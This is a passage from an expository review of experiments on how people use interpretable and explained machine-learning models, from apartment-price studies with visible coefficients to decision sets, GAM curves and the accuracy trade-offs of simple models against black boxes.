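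Presentation did matter for the three-bathroom apartment. People who could see the model's coefficients priced it at about $1.43 million on average, while those who couldn't priced it at about $1.31 million. Everyone's estimate was probably too high, but people who could see the $350,000 coefficient stayed closer to the model's mistaken prediction.

Results for the real two-bathroom apartment are less clear. The groups that saw the model's coefficients missed the sale price by more than the groups that didn't, and people with no model did better than everyone else. But the four groups did not differ detectably in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction. These results are hard to reconcile. If an estimate lies between the sale price and the model's prediction, moving it closer to one moves it the same distance away from the other, so a clear difference on one measure should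 appear on both. The invented apartment is stronger evidence of harm, even though it has no actual sale price.

### Experiment 2: cheaper apartments

Participants outside New York may have relied on the model because they were unfamiliar with prices as high as the city's. In Experiment 2, the researchers therefore divided the prices by ten, to an average of about $120,000, and repeated the procedure with 750 new participants. This time, they predicted that people who could see inside the model would be worse at correcting its mistakes.

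The results closely matched those of Experiment 1. Simulation error was $12,000 for the visible two-feature model and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the other three. People again followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. For the three-bathroom apartment, which the model now priced at about $150,000, the average estimates were $146,000 and $136,000 with visible coefficients, compared with $132,000 and $122,000 with hidden ones. People in Experiment 1 had reported slightly higher confidence in the visible two-feature model, but this difference did not recur.

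### Experiment 3: estimate first, then see the model

Experiment 3 had 1,000 new participants and used New York prices again. This time, participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that a model existed. They then saw each apartment again, with their first estimate beside the model's, and gave a final estimate.

People moved roughly 60% of the way to the model's answer in every group. This measure, called weight of advice, was 0.64 for both visible models, 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model. The planned comparison between the visible two-feature and hidden eight-feature models again showed no reliable difference. A fifth group saw the hidden eight-feature model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and followed them just as closely as others followed the model.

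In Experiment 3, people who could see the model's coefficients were no longer worse than the others at correcting the price of either odd apartment. Estimating first may not be the reason, though, because other things changed too. Participants practiced on three apartments instead of ten, had no experience with the model before the test, no longer guessed its predictions, and saw every test apartment twice.

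### Overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes that could explain both the harm in the first two experiments and its absence in the third.

One possible explanation is information overload. A screen full of coefficients may draw attention away from the apartment, so people overlook its odd layout. The researchers mean an overload of visual attention rather than the strain of holding many numbers in mind. Participants in Experiment 3 first looked at each apartment without coefficients on the screen, which gave them a better chance to notice the three bathrooms.

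The other is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen or given. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants' guesses about the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimates. People who knew the formula could work out that it would predict about $1.5 million, so they had a high number in front of them. People with a hidden model apparently assumed, wrongly, that it would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a better starting point. In Experiment 3, the number on the screen was the person's own first estimate, which the model could not have influenced.

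Experiment 4 separated the two causes. The 800 new participants did not guess the model's predictions, so they had no such guess to anchor on. All of them had the two-feature model, half with visible coefficients and half with hidden ones. Within each half, some participants saw a message with the odd apartments, warning them about the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to consider it. To keep the session short, participants practiced on five apartments and then priced five ordinary ones, the 726-square-foot apartment from before, another ordinary one, and a stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The model priced this last apartment at $1.1 million, but would have priced it at $440,000 with one bathroom.

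| Average estimate | Visible, no message | Hidden, no message | Visible, message | Hidden, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms, 726 sq ft (model: $1.5 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| Three bathrooms, 350 sq ft (model: $1.1 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Among people who didn't get the message, those who could see the model's coefficients again stayed closer to its mistakes. The gap on the 726-square-foot apartment was $110,000, compared with $120,000 between the corresponding groups in Experiment 1. Removing the guess about the model's prediction hardly changed the gap, so anchoring on that guess can't be the main cause. Participants could still anchor on the model's own price, but everyone saw that price.

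With the message, the gap disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For the 350-square-foot apartment, it shrank from $110,000 to $50,000, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The message also lowered estimates in the groups with hidden coefficients, but by less. Estimates were still high. The lowest group average for the 350-square-foot apartment was $840,000, while four one-bedroom apartments of 532 to 550 square feet in the earlier experiments had sold for between $525,000 and $824,000.

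Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read this as support for the overload explanation, because pointing out the layout helped most where the screen was fullest. Their data fit that reading but do not establish it. The message drew attention to the layout and also told people to act on it, so it would have helped both someone who had overlooked the three bathrooms and someone who had noticed them but trusted the price anyway. The second person may have found the price easier to accept because they could follow the sum from three bathrooms to $1.5 million. The researchers did not record where participants looked or ask them to explain their reasoning, so the experiment does not show which of these people the message helped.

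The results from the eight-feature groups also fit poorly with the overload account. If too much information were the whole problem, the visible eight-feature model should have hurt people's judgment of the three-bathroom apartment the most, but the visible two-feature model hurt it more in both Experiment 1 and Experiment 2. In Experiment 1, averaging across the visible and hidden versions, people with two-feature models priced the apartment about $105,000 higher than people with eight-feature models. The difference between visible and hidden coefficients was only slightly larger, at about $125,000. Possibly, a two-feature model makes it obvious that bathrooms count for a lot, even with the coefficients hidden. That would have led people to expect a high price, which fits anchoring better than overload. Experiment 4 could not test this because it used only the two-feature model.

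### Eight visible coefficients

After Experiment 4, the researchers went back to the data on ordinary apartments from the first two experiments and compared the visible eight-feature model with the other three. In both experiments, people who had that model were the worst at predicting their model's output. Their own estimates were also the furthest from the model's predictions and the least accurate.

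The largest effect was on simulation, people's ability to predict the model's output. In Experiment 1, people who saw all eight coefficients missed the model's prediction by $261,000, while people with the same model hidden missed by $239,000. Showing people a formula they can't work out in their heads may be worse than showing them none, perhaps because they attempt part of the sum and go wrong. The loss in accuracy between any two groups was small, at most $16,000 in Experiment 1 (about 1% of the average sale price) and $4,000 in Experiment 2 (about 3%).

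This analysis deserves less weight than the planned ones because the researchers chose it after seeing the pattern in the averages. Something besides the formula's length may also have caused the trouble. The eight-feature formula had a negative coefficient for total rooms, which corrected for the overlap between that feature and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Someone who did not know this could easily have thought the model was wrong to lower the price for an extra room, and trusted it less. Other studies have varied a model's length, structure and layout to test which kinds of complexity matter (see the next section).

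On ordinary apartments, people with the visible eight-feature model lost accuracy by distrusting it and departing from predictions that were better than their own. On the three-bathroom apartment, they were right to depart from the model, and their average estimate of $1.38 million was better than the $1.48 million from people who could follow the formula.

### When a person knows something the model does not

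The participants with a two-feature model were in what decision researchers call a broken-leg situation. The name comes from an anecdote about a model that predicts very well whether people will go to the movies in a given week. Anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person. Such situations are common. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicts readmission from seven yes-or-no features, while the doctor has the full medical record, and a bail model that uses age and past failures to appear in court, while the judge can also see and question the defendant.

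Participants who could see the two-feature model's formula gave the estimates closest to the model's, even though they could see that the apartment had one bedroom and that the formula gave bedrooms no weight. They could have used this information to correct the price. On the ordinary apartments, the features the formula left out were nearly useless, since a model with all eight features was no more accurate than a model with two.

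Other experiments gave people more useful information. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products using an algorithm and private information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's instead of considering which had better information about the product, and this raised their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling users what the algorithm takes into account (feature transparency) reduced errors by 25%, even with an algorithm that was otherwise a black box. A further intervention, which encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, reduced errors by 34%.

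The two sets of results are compatible. In the apartment experiments, everyone with a model knew which features it used, even when the coefficients were hidden. The demand experiments measured the value of knowing those features. Together, the results suggest that listing a model's features can help people see where their own knowledge is useful, and that adding the coefficients may help little or do harm. However, the tasks differ in many other ways, and no single experiment here compared a bare prediction, a list of features and a full formula.

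Reminding people of what a model lacks does not always help either. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, had 664 people price houses in Ames, Iowa, with a model that could not use some of the eight features on the screen. Some participants saw reminders about the missing features with each house, which made them more likely to combine the model's price with their own judgment but did not make their estimates more accurate. Participants with little experience of browsing homes did worse when the practice phase made them aware that features were missing, but reminders naming the specific features with each house reduced that harm. In every group, people with the model were more accurate than the model alone, unlike in the New York experiments. A likely reason is that some of the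 features missing from the Ames model were useful for predicting price.

### How far the results reach

The evidence that people who see a short formula can predict its output is solid. The effect was large, the researchers predicted it, and it appeared in both experiments that tested it. The finding that a visible formula makes mistakes harder to correct appeared in Experiments 1 and 2 and in the groups without a message in Experiment 4, with new participants each time. But one team ran all three experiments, using much the same apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so others can check the analysis.

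The evidence on mistakes is narrow in other ways. It comes from three unusual apartments, two of them invented, and the model overpriced all three because of the same coefficient. The mistakes also came at the end of a short session in which the model had generally been helpful. The participants were laypeople who were paid a flat fee and had no stake in the price, so they may have looked at the apartments less carefully than a buyer or an appraiser would. The models were linear, and the hidden ones came without any explanation, so the experiments didn't directly test black-box models explained with LIME or SHAP.

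In *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process* (2023), a related study by other researchers, people judged melanoma with an algorithm's help. Their predictions differed from the algorithm's by about 17% on average, and making the algorithm transparent did not detectably change that difference. Similarly, showing people the apartment model's coefficients did not make them follow it more closely. The melanoma study appears to have had only about 60 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

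Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked whether the benefit of fewer features carries over to a different task. They recruited 796 people from Mechanical Turk, as the apartment experiments had, and showed them explanations of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. Participants had to choose the model that would be more accurate on New York listings. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was always the right answer. Each explanation was a bar chart of the most important features. The number of bars, which varied from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect on the choices. People were close to guessing, with between 51% and 62% correct depending on the type of explanation, and those who saw bars of random length got 55%. Dinu and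 colleagues question whether the ability to predict a model's output is a good stand-in for the ability to judge the model. They did not repeat the apartment experiments and do not dispute their results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made three suggestions based on their results. Software could warn users about unusual cases, perhaps with a second model that detects them. It could ask people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, an approach other researchers have since tested (see the section on people who beat the model alone). It could also hide the coefficients until the user asks for them. Experiment 4 supports warning users, at least when the warnings are correct. A real detector would miss some unusual cases and flag some ordinary ones, and the experiment does not show how people would respond to those errors.

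The researchers themselves used the visible formula to find the model's weakness. They saw the $350,000 coefficient, realized that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms in a small apartment, and built their test cases around it. This would have been much harder with a black box. But they knew how linear models work and were looking for a way to make this one fail, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Visible coefficients may therefore be more useful to someone inspecting a model before anyone relies on it than to someone using it case by case.

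## What makes a transparent model hard to use?

In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw none, but the formula's length may not have been the only cause. Other researchers have varied one kind of complexity at a time and measured how it affected readers' speed and accuracy.

### Length, new concepts and repetition

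A group at Harvard and Google ran the most systematic of these experiments, using decision sets, which are groups of if-then rules that a person can read in any order to find the one that fits the case. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported the first version, and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended it.

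The rules described imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They recommended meals in one version of the experiment and medicines in the other. A typical rule suggested spices or a mix of vegetables and grains if the alien was calm, or if it was nodding and the weather was sunny. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble those an algorithm might learn, which let them change one property of the rules and hold the others fixed.

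The 2018 study used only the second of these tasks, and the 2019 study used all three:

- Simulation: given the alien's situation and the rules, choose something the system would recommend.
- Verification: given a recommendation as well, say whether the rules support it.
- What-if question: given a change to one fact about the alien, say whether the recommendation goes from right to wrong or the reverse.

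The researchers varied how long the rules were, how many new concepts they included and how often each condition appeared. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. For instance, one rule set defined "windy" to mean that the alien was checking the news or coughing, then used the word in other rules. The researchers could also leave a concept unnamed and write out "checking the news or coughing" wherever it applied.

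The table shows how many seconds each change added, on average, to a correct answer. The first figure in each cell is for meals and the second for medicines.

| Change | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 15.3 / 11.8 | 7.9 / 13.0 |
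| One more appearance of each condition | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

In both studies, each new concept added more time than each new line, and repetition added little. In the 2019 study, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. Length had a larger effect in the 2018 study, where going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds, about as much as four extra concepts.

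These results bear on how designers simplify models. Some algorithms that learn decision sets try to keep the rules from overlapping, which reduces repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers should worry more about the length of the rules and the concepts the rules introduce than about repetition.

Naming a concept made people slower, although the researchers had expected it to save time by sparing readers from working through the same long condition again. The reader has to find the concept's definition, work out whether it applies, and then find the rule that uses it, instead of reading one long line. The experiment may exaggerate this slowdown, because "windy" is a strange name for coughing, each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, and every question brought a new alien with new definitions. A doctor who meets a familiar term such as "diabetic" in a rule has no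 definition to look up. In an earlier experiment summarized by Lage and colleagues, Schmid and colleagues (2016) found that intermediate concepts sometimes speed up simulation if people recognize them.

None of the changes to the rules reliably affected accuracy in the 2019 study. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably took longer over harder rules instead of making more mistakes. Pilot participants were much less accurate when they had to answer quickly or within a time limit. People with little time to check a model's output might therefore make more mistakes on harder rules, rather than just taking longer.

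The accuracy figures also leave out many of the people who found the rules hardest. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analyzed only 367, excluding the rest mainly because they failed the practice questions. Some were rushing to get paid, but others may not have understood the rules.

Simulation was the fastest task. Verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer, and what-if questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer and produced more wrong answers. This is likely because people simulate the model first and then do the additional reasoning.

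### Rules and weights

The decision-set experiments compared rules with other rules. Studies comparing different forms of model go back decades, and their results conflict. Lage and colleagues list several of these studies. Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found that people preferred decision trees to tables, but Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people judging credit applications preferred tables and were more accurate with them. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) found that people described a model's behavior faster and more accurately from a decision set than from a rule list.

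Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tried to explain such conflicts by studying how people reason with each form. They trained one neural network to sort wines by quality and another to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, each using six features. They then approximated each network with two surrogate models, a decision tree and a linear formula, and chose cases so that each surrogate agreed with its network 90% of the time. To keep people from using what they knew about wine or mushrooms, they labelled the outcomes "Type 1" and "Type 2".

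In the first study, 24 students thought aloud while predicting the network's answers. With a tree, they started at the top and followed the branches, comparing one feature with one cut-off at a time. With the formula, some multiplied each feature by its weight and roughly added the results, skipping the small ones. Others ignored the numbers and remembered only which features pushed the answer toward each type, then checked whether the wine or mushroom had a high or low value for them.

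The main study had 340 online participants, who each saw trees, weights, or a random mixture of the two. Each person predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory, and learned the right answer after each case. Then, in 40 what-if cases, they had to change one feature so that the network would give the other answer.

Participants correctly predicted the network's output in 78.7% of mushroom cases and 74.8% of wine cases when they could see the tree, and in 63.9% of both when they worked from memory. Hiding the weights made no significant difference to participants who had seen the formula. On wine cases, these participants did better from memory than those who had learned a tree (72.3% against 63.9%).

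Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that decision trees are harder to remember than the weights in a formula. A tree with three levels has up to seven questions, each with a feature, a cut-off and two branches, and forgetting one of them can leave the reader stuck or on the wrong path. One student compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct cut-off, 0.72. Someone who forgets one weight can still add up the others, and knowing only the direction of the largest weights is often enough.

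Trees were not harder to use when people could see them. On the mushroom data, people who could see a tree did much better than people with weights, who got 65.6% right. The mushroom features have more nonlinear effects, which a tree can represent and a linear formula can't. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree. So the better form depended on the data and on whether people could see the explanation.

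It is less clear that people had learned the weights. Seeing the weights rather than remembering them made no difference, which could also mean that many participants did not use them much in either case. Everyone found out the network's answer after each prediction, so they could have picked up patterns from the cases and answers alone. No group saw only cases and answers, so the study can't show how much people learned from either explanation.

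The size of the explanation made no significant difference. Some participants had a tree with two levels or a formula with three weights, while others had three levels or six weights. The visible eight-feature apartment formula did hurt performance, but participants there had to work out a price, so every error in the sum counted. Here they only had to choose between two answers, and a rough idea of the largest contributions was often enough. The range of sizes was also narrow.

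As in the decision-set experiments, many people never reached the main task. Three hundred people failed a comprehension test about the screen and the explanations, almost as many as took part.

### Working backward from an answer

What-if questions were the hardest task in this study too. For wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of cases with weights and 26.8% with trees. For mushrooms, the forms did not differ significantly. These figures exaggerate the gap between the tasks because guessing has a different success rate in each. Someone who guesses which of two answers the network will give is right half the time, but in the what-if task a person has to find a change that works.

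Still, working backward is harder. A person can predict an answer from a formula by calculating one sum, but to change the answer, they have to estimate how far the sum is from the dividing line, choose a feature and work out how much to change it. Sometimes no realistic value of that feature is enough. One student lowered a wine's alcohol as far as it would go, but alcohol's weight in the formula was too small to change the answer.

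Moving a feature past a cut-off in a decision tree sends the case down another branch, but that branch has its own tests and may lead to the same prediction. Some of the students changed the feature at the top of the tree, and others changed the one at the bottom. Some repeated a change they had made in an earlier case, whether or not it suited the new one.

To estimate how often people used each method, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer simulation of a user who has an imperfect memory and weighs accuracy against time. Across 12 conditions, its accuracy in predicting the networks' answers had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' accuracy. The correlation was weaker for what-if cases, at 0.72. The researchers had to infer from the simulation that people with trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of what-if cases, because they did not ask the 340 participants how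 they made their choices.

The simulation also suggests that some of the failures came from the surrogate tree, not from human reasoning. When simulated users moved a wine past a cut-off with the tree in view, they changed the tree's answer 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. A surrogate can agree with a network on 90% of cases and still put the dividing line in the wrong place, so a person who reads the tree perfectly will still make changes that fail. A built-in explanation would not have this problem.

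### Bends in a curve

A generalized additive model (GAM) shows each feature's contribution as a curve. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) tested which properties of a curve make it demanding to read. The researchers took 144 curves from three types of model trained on 20 real datasets, and removed the labels so that only the shape remained. The 57 participants had all passed a short test of reading line graphs. They ranked curves by difficulty, chose the harder of two curves, and rated the mental effort for each curve from 1 to 9.

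The best predictor of these ratings was the number of kinks, the points where a curve turns from rising to falling or the reverse:

predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

Because the formula uses a logarithm, each additional kink adds less to the predicted effort than the one before. The first adds almost a full point and the twelfth adds about 0.1. In one example, three models produced curves for the same feature with 4, 6 and 50 kinks, and the formula predicts efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. A developer could reasonably choose between the first two by accuracy alone, but the third may be too hard to read.

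The formula explains 86.4% of the differences between curves in how hard people rated them on average. An older measure from research on graph reading, which counts the areas between changes of trend, did almost as well, at 85.7%. In a preliminary analysis, Kruschel and colleagues also found that more people misread values from curves with higher difficulty scores under the formula. They did not test whether kinks make people worse at predicting a whole model's output or making decisions with its help. Participants saw each curve alone, while someone using an additive model has to read one for every feature and add the results.

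### Letting the computer do the arithmetic

A designer can also leave a model unchanged and do some of the reader's work for them. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* with a linear model that sorted graduate school applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. The model used 15 features, almost twice as many as the longer apartment formula.

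The experiment, run in August 2018, had 199 participants in five groups. One group saw only a list of the features. The other four saw profiles of applicants with the model's decisions. Some of these four groups also saw a bar chart showing how the features' contributions added up to the decision. Some could change an applicant's features and watch the decision change, while others could only browse 20 fixed profiles.

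Everyone then answered 12 questions. Some asked which category the model would choose for an applicant, and others asked which change would improve an applicant's chances. To check that people were not relying on common sense about admissions, the researchers hid the names of three features and asked how each affected the decision.

| What participants saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Extra minutes |
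|---|---|---|
| List of features | 4.6 | – |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Fixed profiles and bar chart | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Adjustable profile | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Adjustable profile and bar chart | 7.5 | 7.1 |

On average, the bar chart added about one correct answer and the ability to change a profile added about two. The difference between fixed profiles and the plain list was too small to be reliable, and so was the extra time spent by the two groups with fixed profiles. People who could change a profile spent almost five minutes longer than those who couldn't, so part of their advantage may come from the extra time. Even the best group got more than a third of the answers wrong.

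The bar chart helped with 15 features, although showing eight coefficients had hurt participants in the apartment study. One likely reason is that the chart showed each feature's contribution already calculated, while apartment participants had to multiply and add themselves. The comparison groups also differed, since people with a hidden apartment model had seen its predictions for many apartments, whereas people with only a list of admissions features had seen no decisions. Adjustable profiles also make what-if questions much easier, because a person can try a change and see the result instead of reasoning backward.

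People rated their own understanding of the model about half a point higher on a seven-point scale when they could change a profile, but not when they saw the bar chart. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made the model's complexity visible and left people less confident. None of the displays changed how much people trusted the model.

### Easy to compute, hard to predict

In all of these experiments, the difficulty came from steps that a person had to carry out or remember. But people can predict a system's output without following its steps. For example, most people could guess whether a good image classifier will label a photograph as a cat or a dog, although nobody could reproduce its calculations.

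In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind. A classifier that separates crows from ravens is not available to most people. An algorithm is compact if people can think of it as one idea, however many features it uses. A classifier that picks out ten unrelated dog breeds is not compact. An algorithm is aligned if it applies the idea in the same way as the person. A classifier that often mistakes cats for dogs is not aligned.

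They tested the theory with 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Some were trivial to compute and others used large neural networks:

| Rule for ranking posts | How the computer applies it | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Reads one number | None |
| Presented as factual | Asks the language model GPT-4o for a score | None |
| Most first-person pronouns | Counts words | Available |
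| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Does a short sum | Compact |
| Likes with random noise added | Reads one number and changes it | Aligned |

Each of the 1,250 participants saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, without being told what the algorithm was. They practiced guessing which of two new posts it would rank higher, with feedback, and then guessed without feedback. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

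Participants chose correctly 85% of the time on average for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, against 54% for the other 20. The lowest average among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the others was 61.6%. When an algorithm failed even one condition, performance was close to guessing. Participants did well with GPT-4o's scores for factual presentation, which take billions of calculations, but badly with a count of pronouns.

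Most failures happened because participants did not find the rule. Participants who described their algorithm's rule exactly predicted 97.5% of its choices, but only 11% of all participants gave an exact or close description. The others usually relied on familiar ideas. When an algorithm ignored likes, replies and views, 44% of participants still thought it used them. Some added more features to their theory as their guesses failed, without saying how the algorithm combined them. A wrong theory could still predict correctly. For example, ranking by replies gave the same answers as ranking by likes.

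Readers of a decision set face a different problem, because they have the rules in front of them. If the researchers had told participants that the algorithm counted first-person pronouns, most would probably have predicted its output easily. A sentence of explanation can fix a lack of availability, but it would help less with the formula that uses likes, retweets and views, because a person who knew the formula would still have to calculate it for every post.

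The experiment supports part of the theory better than the whole. The alignment condition nearly restates the result, since a person who applies the same idea in the same way as the algorithm will naturally predict its output. The more informative finding is that unfamiliar or composite rules are hard to discover even when the computation is simple. Popowski and colleagues also decided which algorithms met which conditions, and they accept that the line between compact and not compact is unclear. They designed some of the algorithms to fail, and tested only one kind of task in one short session.

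A model's difficulty for a reader is therefore separate from the amount of computation it does, and depends on what the reader already knows. People can use a familiar idea such as toxicity without following the millions of calculations behind it, because they already have a sense of what it covers. An unfamiliar idea such as the aliens' "windy" adds about six seconds to the time people take to apply a rule, though a computer applies it instantly. The size of a model matters most when people have to work through it step by step.

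Predicting a complex model through a familiar idea doesn't help people anticipate its errors. For example, someone who predicts a toxicity filter's output by asking whether a post is toxic will expect the filter to agree with them every time. Popowski and colleagues note that noticing errors often requires some knowledge of how the algorithm works internally, and they did not test their theory on error detection.

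## Do people do better with an interpretable model or with an explained black box?

A bank can give its loan officers a model they can read, or a more complex model with a separate program that explains each prediction. This choice changes what the officers see and may also change how accurate the predictions are. If the complex model is more accurate, the officers may decide better even if they learn nothing from the explanations. Several experiments comparing the two arrangements have this problem, so it helps to know first how large the difference in accuracy usually is.

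### How much accuracy a simple model gives up

Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and her co-authors compared complex models with simple ones, such as a few rules, a small decision tree or a linear formula with few parameters. They used nearly 100 standard datasets covering pricing, medical diagnosis, bankruptcy and other subjects. For almost 70% of the datasets, they could use a simple model without losing accuracy, according to the researchers' own summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* (2023).

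This fits Rudin's view that simple models rarely perform much worse on tables with meaningful features, though the black box did better on about 30% of the datasets. The researchers advise companies to build a simple model first and use it as a benchmark for the complex one. They expect simple models to do well on noisy data and black boxes to do better on images, audio and video. Simple models may now keep up on a smaller share of datasets, because newer black boxes for tables, such as TabPFN, perform strongly.

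The gap also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained seven models on each of two public datasets. The models predicted whether a Portuguese high school student would fail the final year in one dataset, and whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000 in the other. The researchers imagined a school that could tutor a quarter of its students and a tax office that could inspect a quarter of the houses. They therefore measured both overall accuracy and precision in the top quarter, which is the share of the cases a model ranked in its top quarter that were failing students or expensive houses.

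| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
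| Baseline that ignores the features | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

XGBoost builds many small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Logistic regression converts the result of a linear formula into a probability. Their overall accuracy is within one percentage point of each other in both tasks. For houses, XGBoost's precision is seven points higher than that of the best interpretable model, the decision tree, so seven more of every 100 inspections would go to houses that deserved one. Logistic regression is slightly ahead on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.85 against XGBoost's 0.83 for students, and 0.85 against 0.84 for houses.

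Every model's scores for students are probably too high, because two of the features, absences and past failures, included information from the year the models had to predict. Bell and colleagues could not remove this information.

The accuracy gap can be much wider on images. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) trained five kinds of model to detect tumors in brain scans. A neural network was right 89% of the time, and none of the other four reached 67%.

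### What the extra accuracy consists of

A complex model can beat a simple one by using interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the shop example from the first section, sales are 100·x1·x2, where x1 is opening hours and x2 is stock. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a black box has learned the formula perfectly.

One way to explain the black box is to draw a partial dependence curve for each feature, which shows the model's average prediction as that feature changes. For opening hours the curve is 50·x1, because on average half of the shelves hold stock. For stock it is 50·x2. To combine them, an analyst centers each curve on zero and adds both to the average sales of 25, which gives

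sales ≈ 50·x1 + 50·x2 − 25

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that this sum is the best possible additive summary of the model when the features are independent. Here it reproduces about 86% of the variation in sales. An analyst who fitted an additive model directly to enough of the same data, without the black box, would get the same formula and miss the same 14%.

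The two arrangements still give different predictions. For a fully stocked shop that is open all day, the additive model predicts 75 and the black box predicts 100, which is correct. A person who reads the curves beside the black box gets the better prediction but can account for only 75 of the 100. They understand no more than someone with the additive model, because the curves leave out the part of the black box that makes it more accurate. A SHAP chart for that day would add up to the full prediction, but its numbers would apply only to that day.

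The result is exact only when features are independent, which they usually aren't in real data. In tests on 13 real datasets, Selbæk and Hammer found that explanations other than partial dependence curves exceeded the supposed maximum 48% of the time.

### Predicting grades with a linear model or a random forest

In a 2020 experiment, Burkart and colleagues compared an interpretable model with explained and unexplained versions of a black box. They asked 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict the final grades of five Portuguese students, on a scale from 0 to 20, using 14 features such as study time and absences. After each guess, participants saw a model's prediction and could revise their answer.

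A quarter of the participants had a linear model, with the features that raised or lowered grades marked in green and red. The rest had a random forest. One group saw only the forest's predictions. A second also saw a LIME explanation for each student, and a third instead saw a global explanation, which consisted of three representative students and the LIME explanations of their predictions. All participants were told their model's mean absolute error, which was 4.64 points for the linear model and 2.90 for the forest.

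| Model and display | Error of first guess | Error of final answer | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, features marked | 6.48 | 5.12 | 0.59 |
| Forest, prediction only | 6.32 | 4.51 | 0.42 |
| Forest with LIME | 6.01 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Forest with global explanation | 6.12 | 3.93 | 0.55 |

People with the linear model made the largest errors, and the differences from all three forest groups were statistically significant. The linear model's predictions were also much worse than the forest's, so these results alone don't show that an explained black box serves people better than an interpretable model.

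If a person moves a share w of the way from their own guess to the model's answer, the error of the result is at most (1 − w) × own error + w × model's error. With the group averages, this bound is 5.4 for the linear model and 4.3 for the forest with LIME. If the linear model had been as accurate as the forest, and people had moved toward it just as far, its bound would have been 4.4. By this rough calculation, the difference in accuracy accounts for most of the gap between the two groups. That leaves little to attribute to the explanations, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

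Burkart and colleagues conclude that people did not rely more on the interpretable model than on the black box. Their data support this for the forest with explanations. But participants moved 59% of the way toward the linear model's answers and only 42% of the way toward the unexplained forest's, a significant difference. Although they had been told their model's error, they followed the weak linear model, which they could partly see, more closely than the much better forest. The instructions may have contributed, because everyone with a forest read that nobody can say with certainty how such a model reaches its predictions, and only one group had no explanations to offset that warning.

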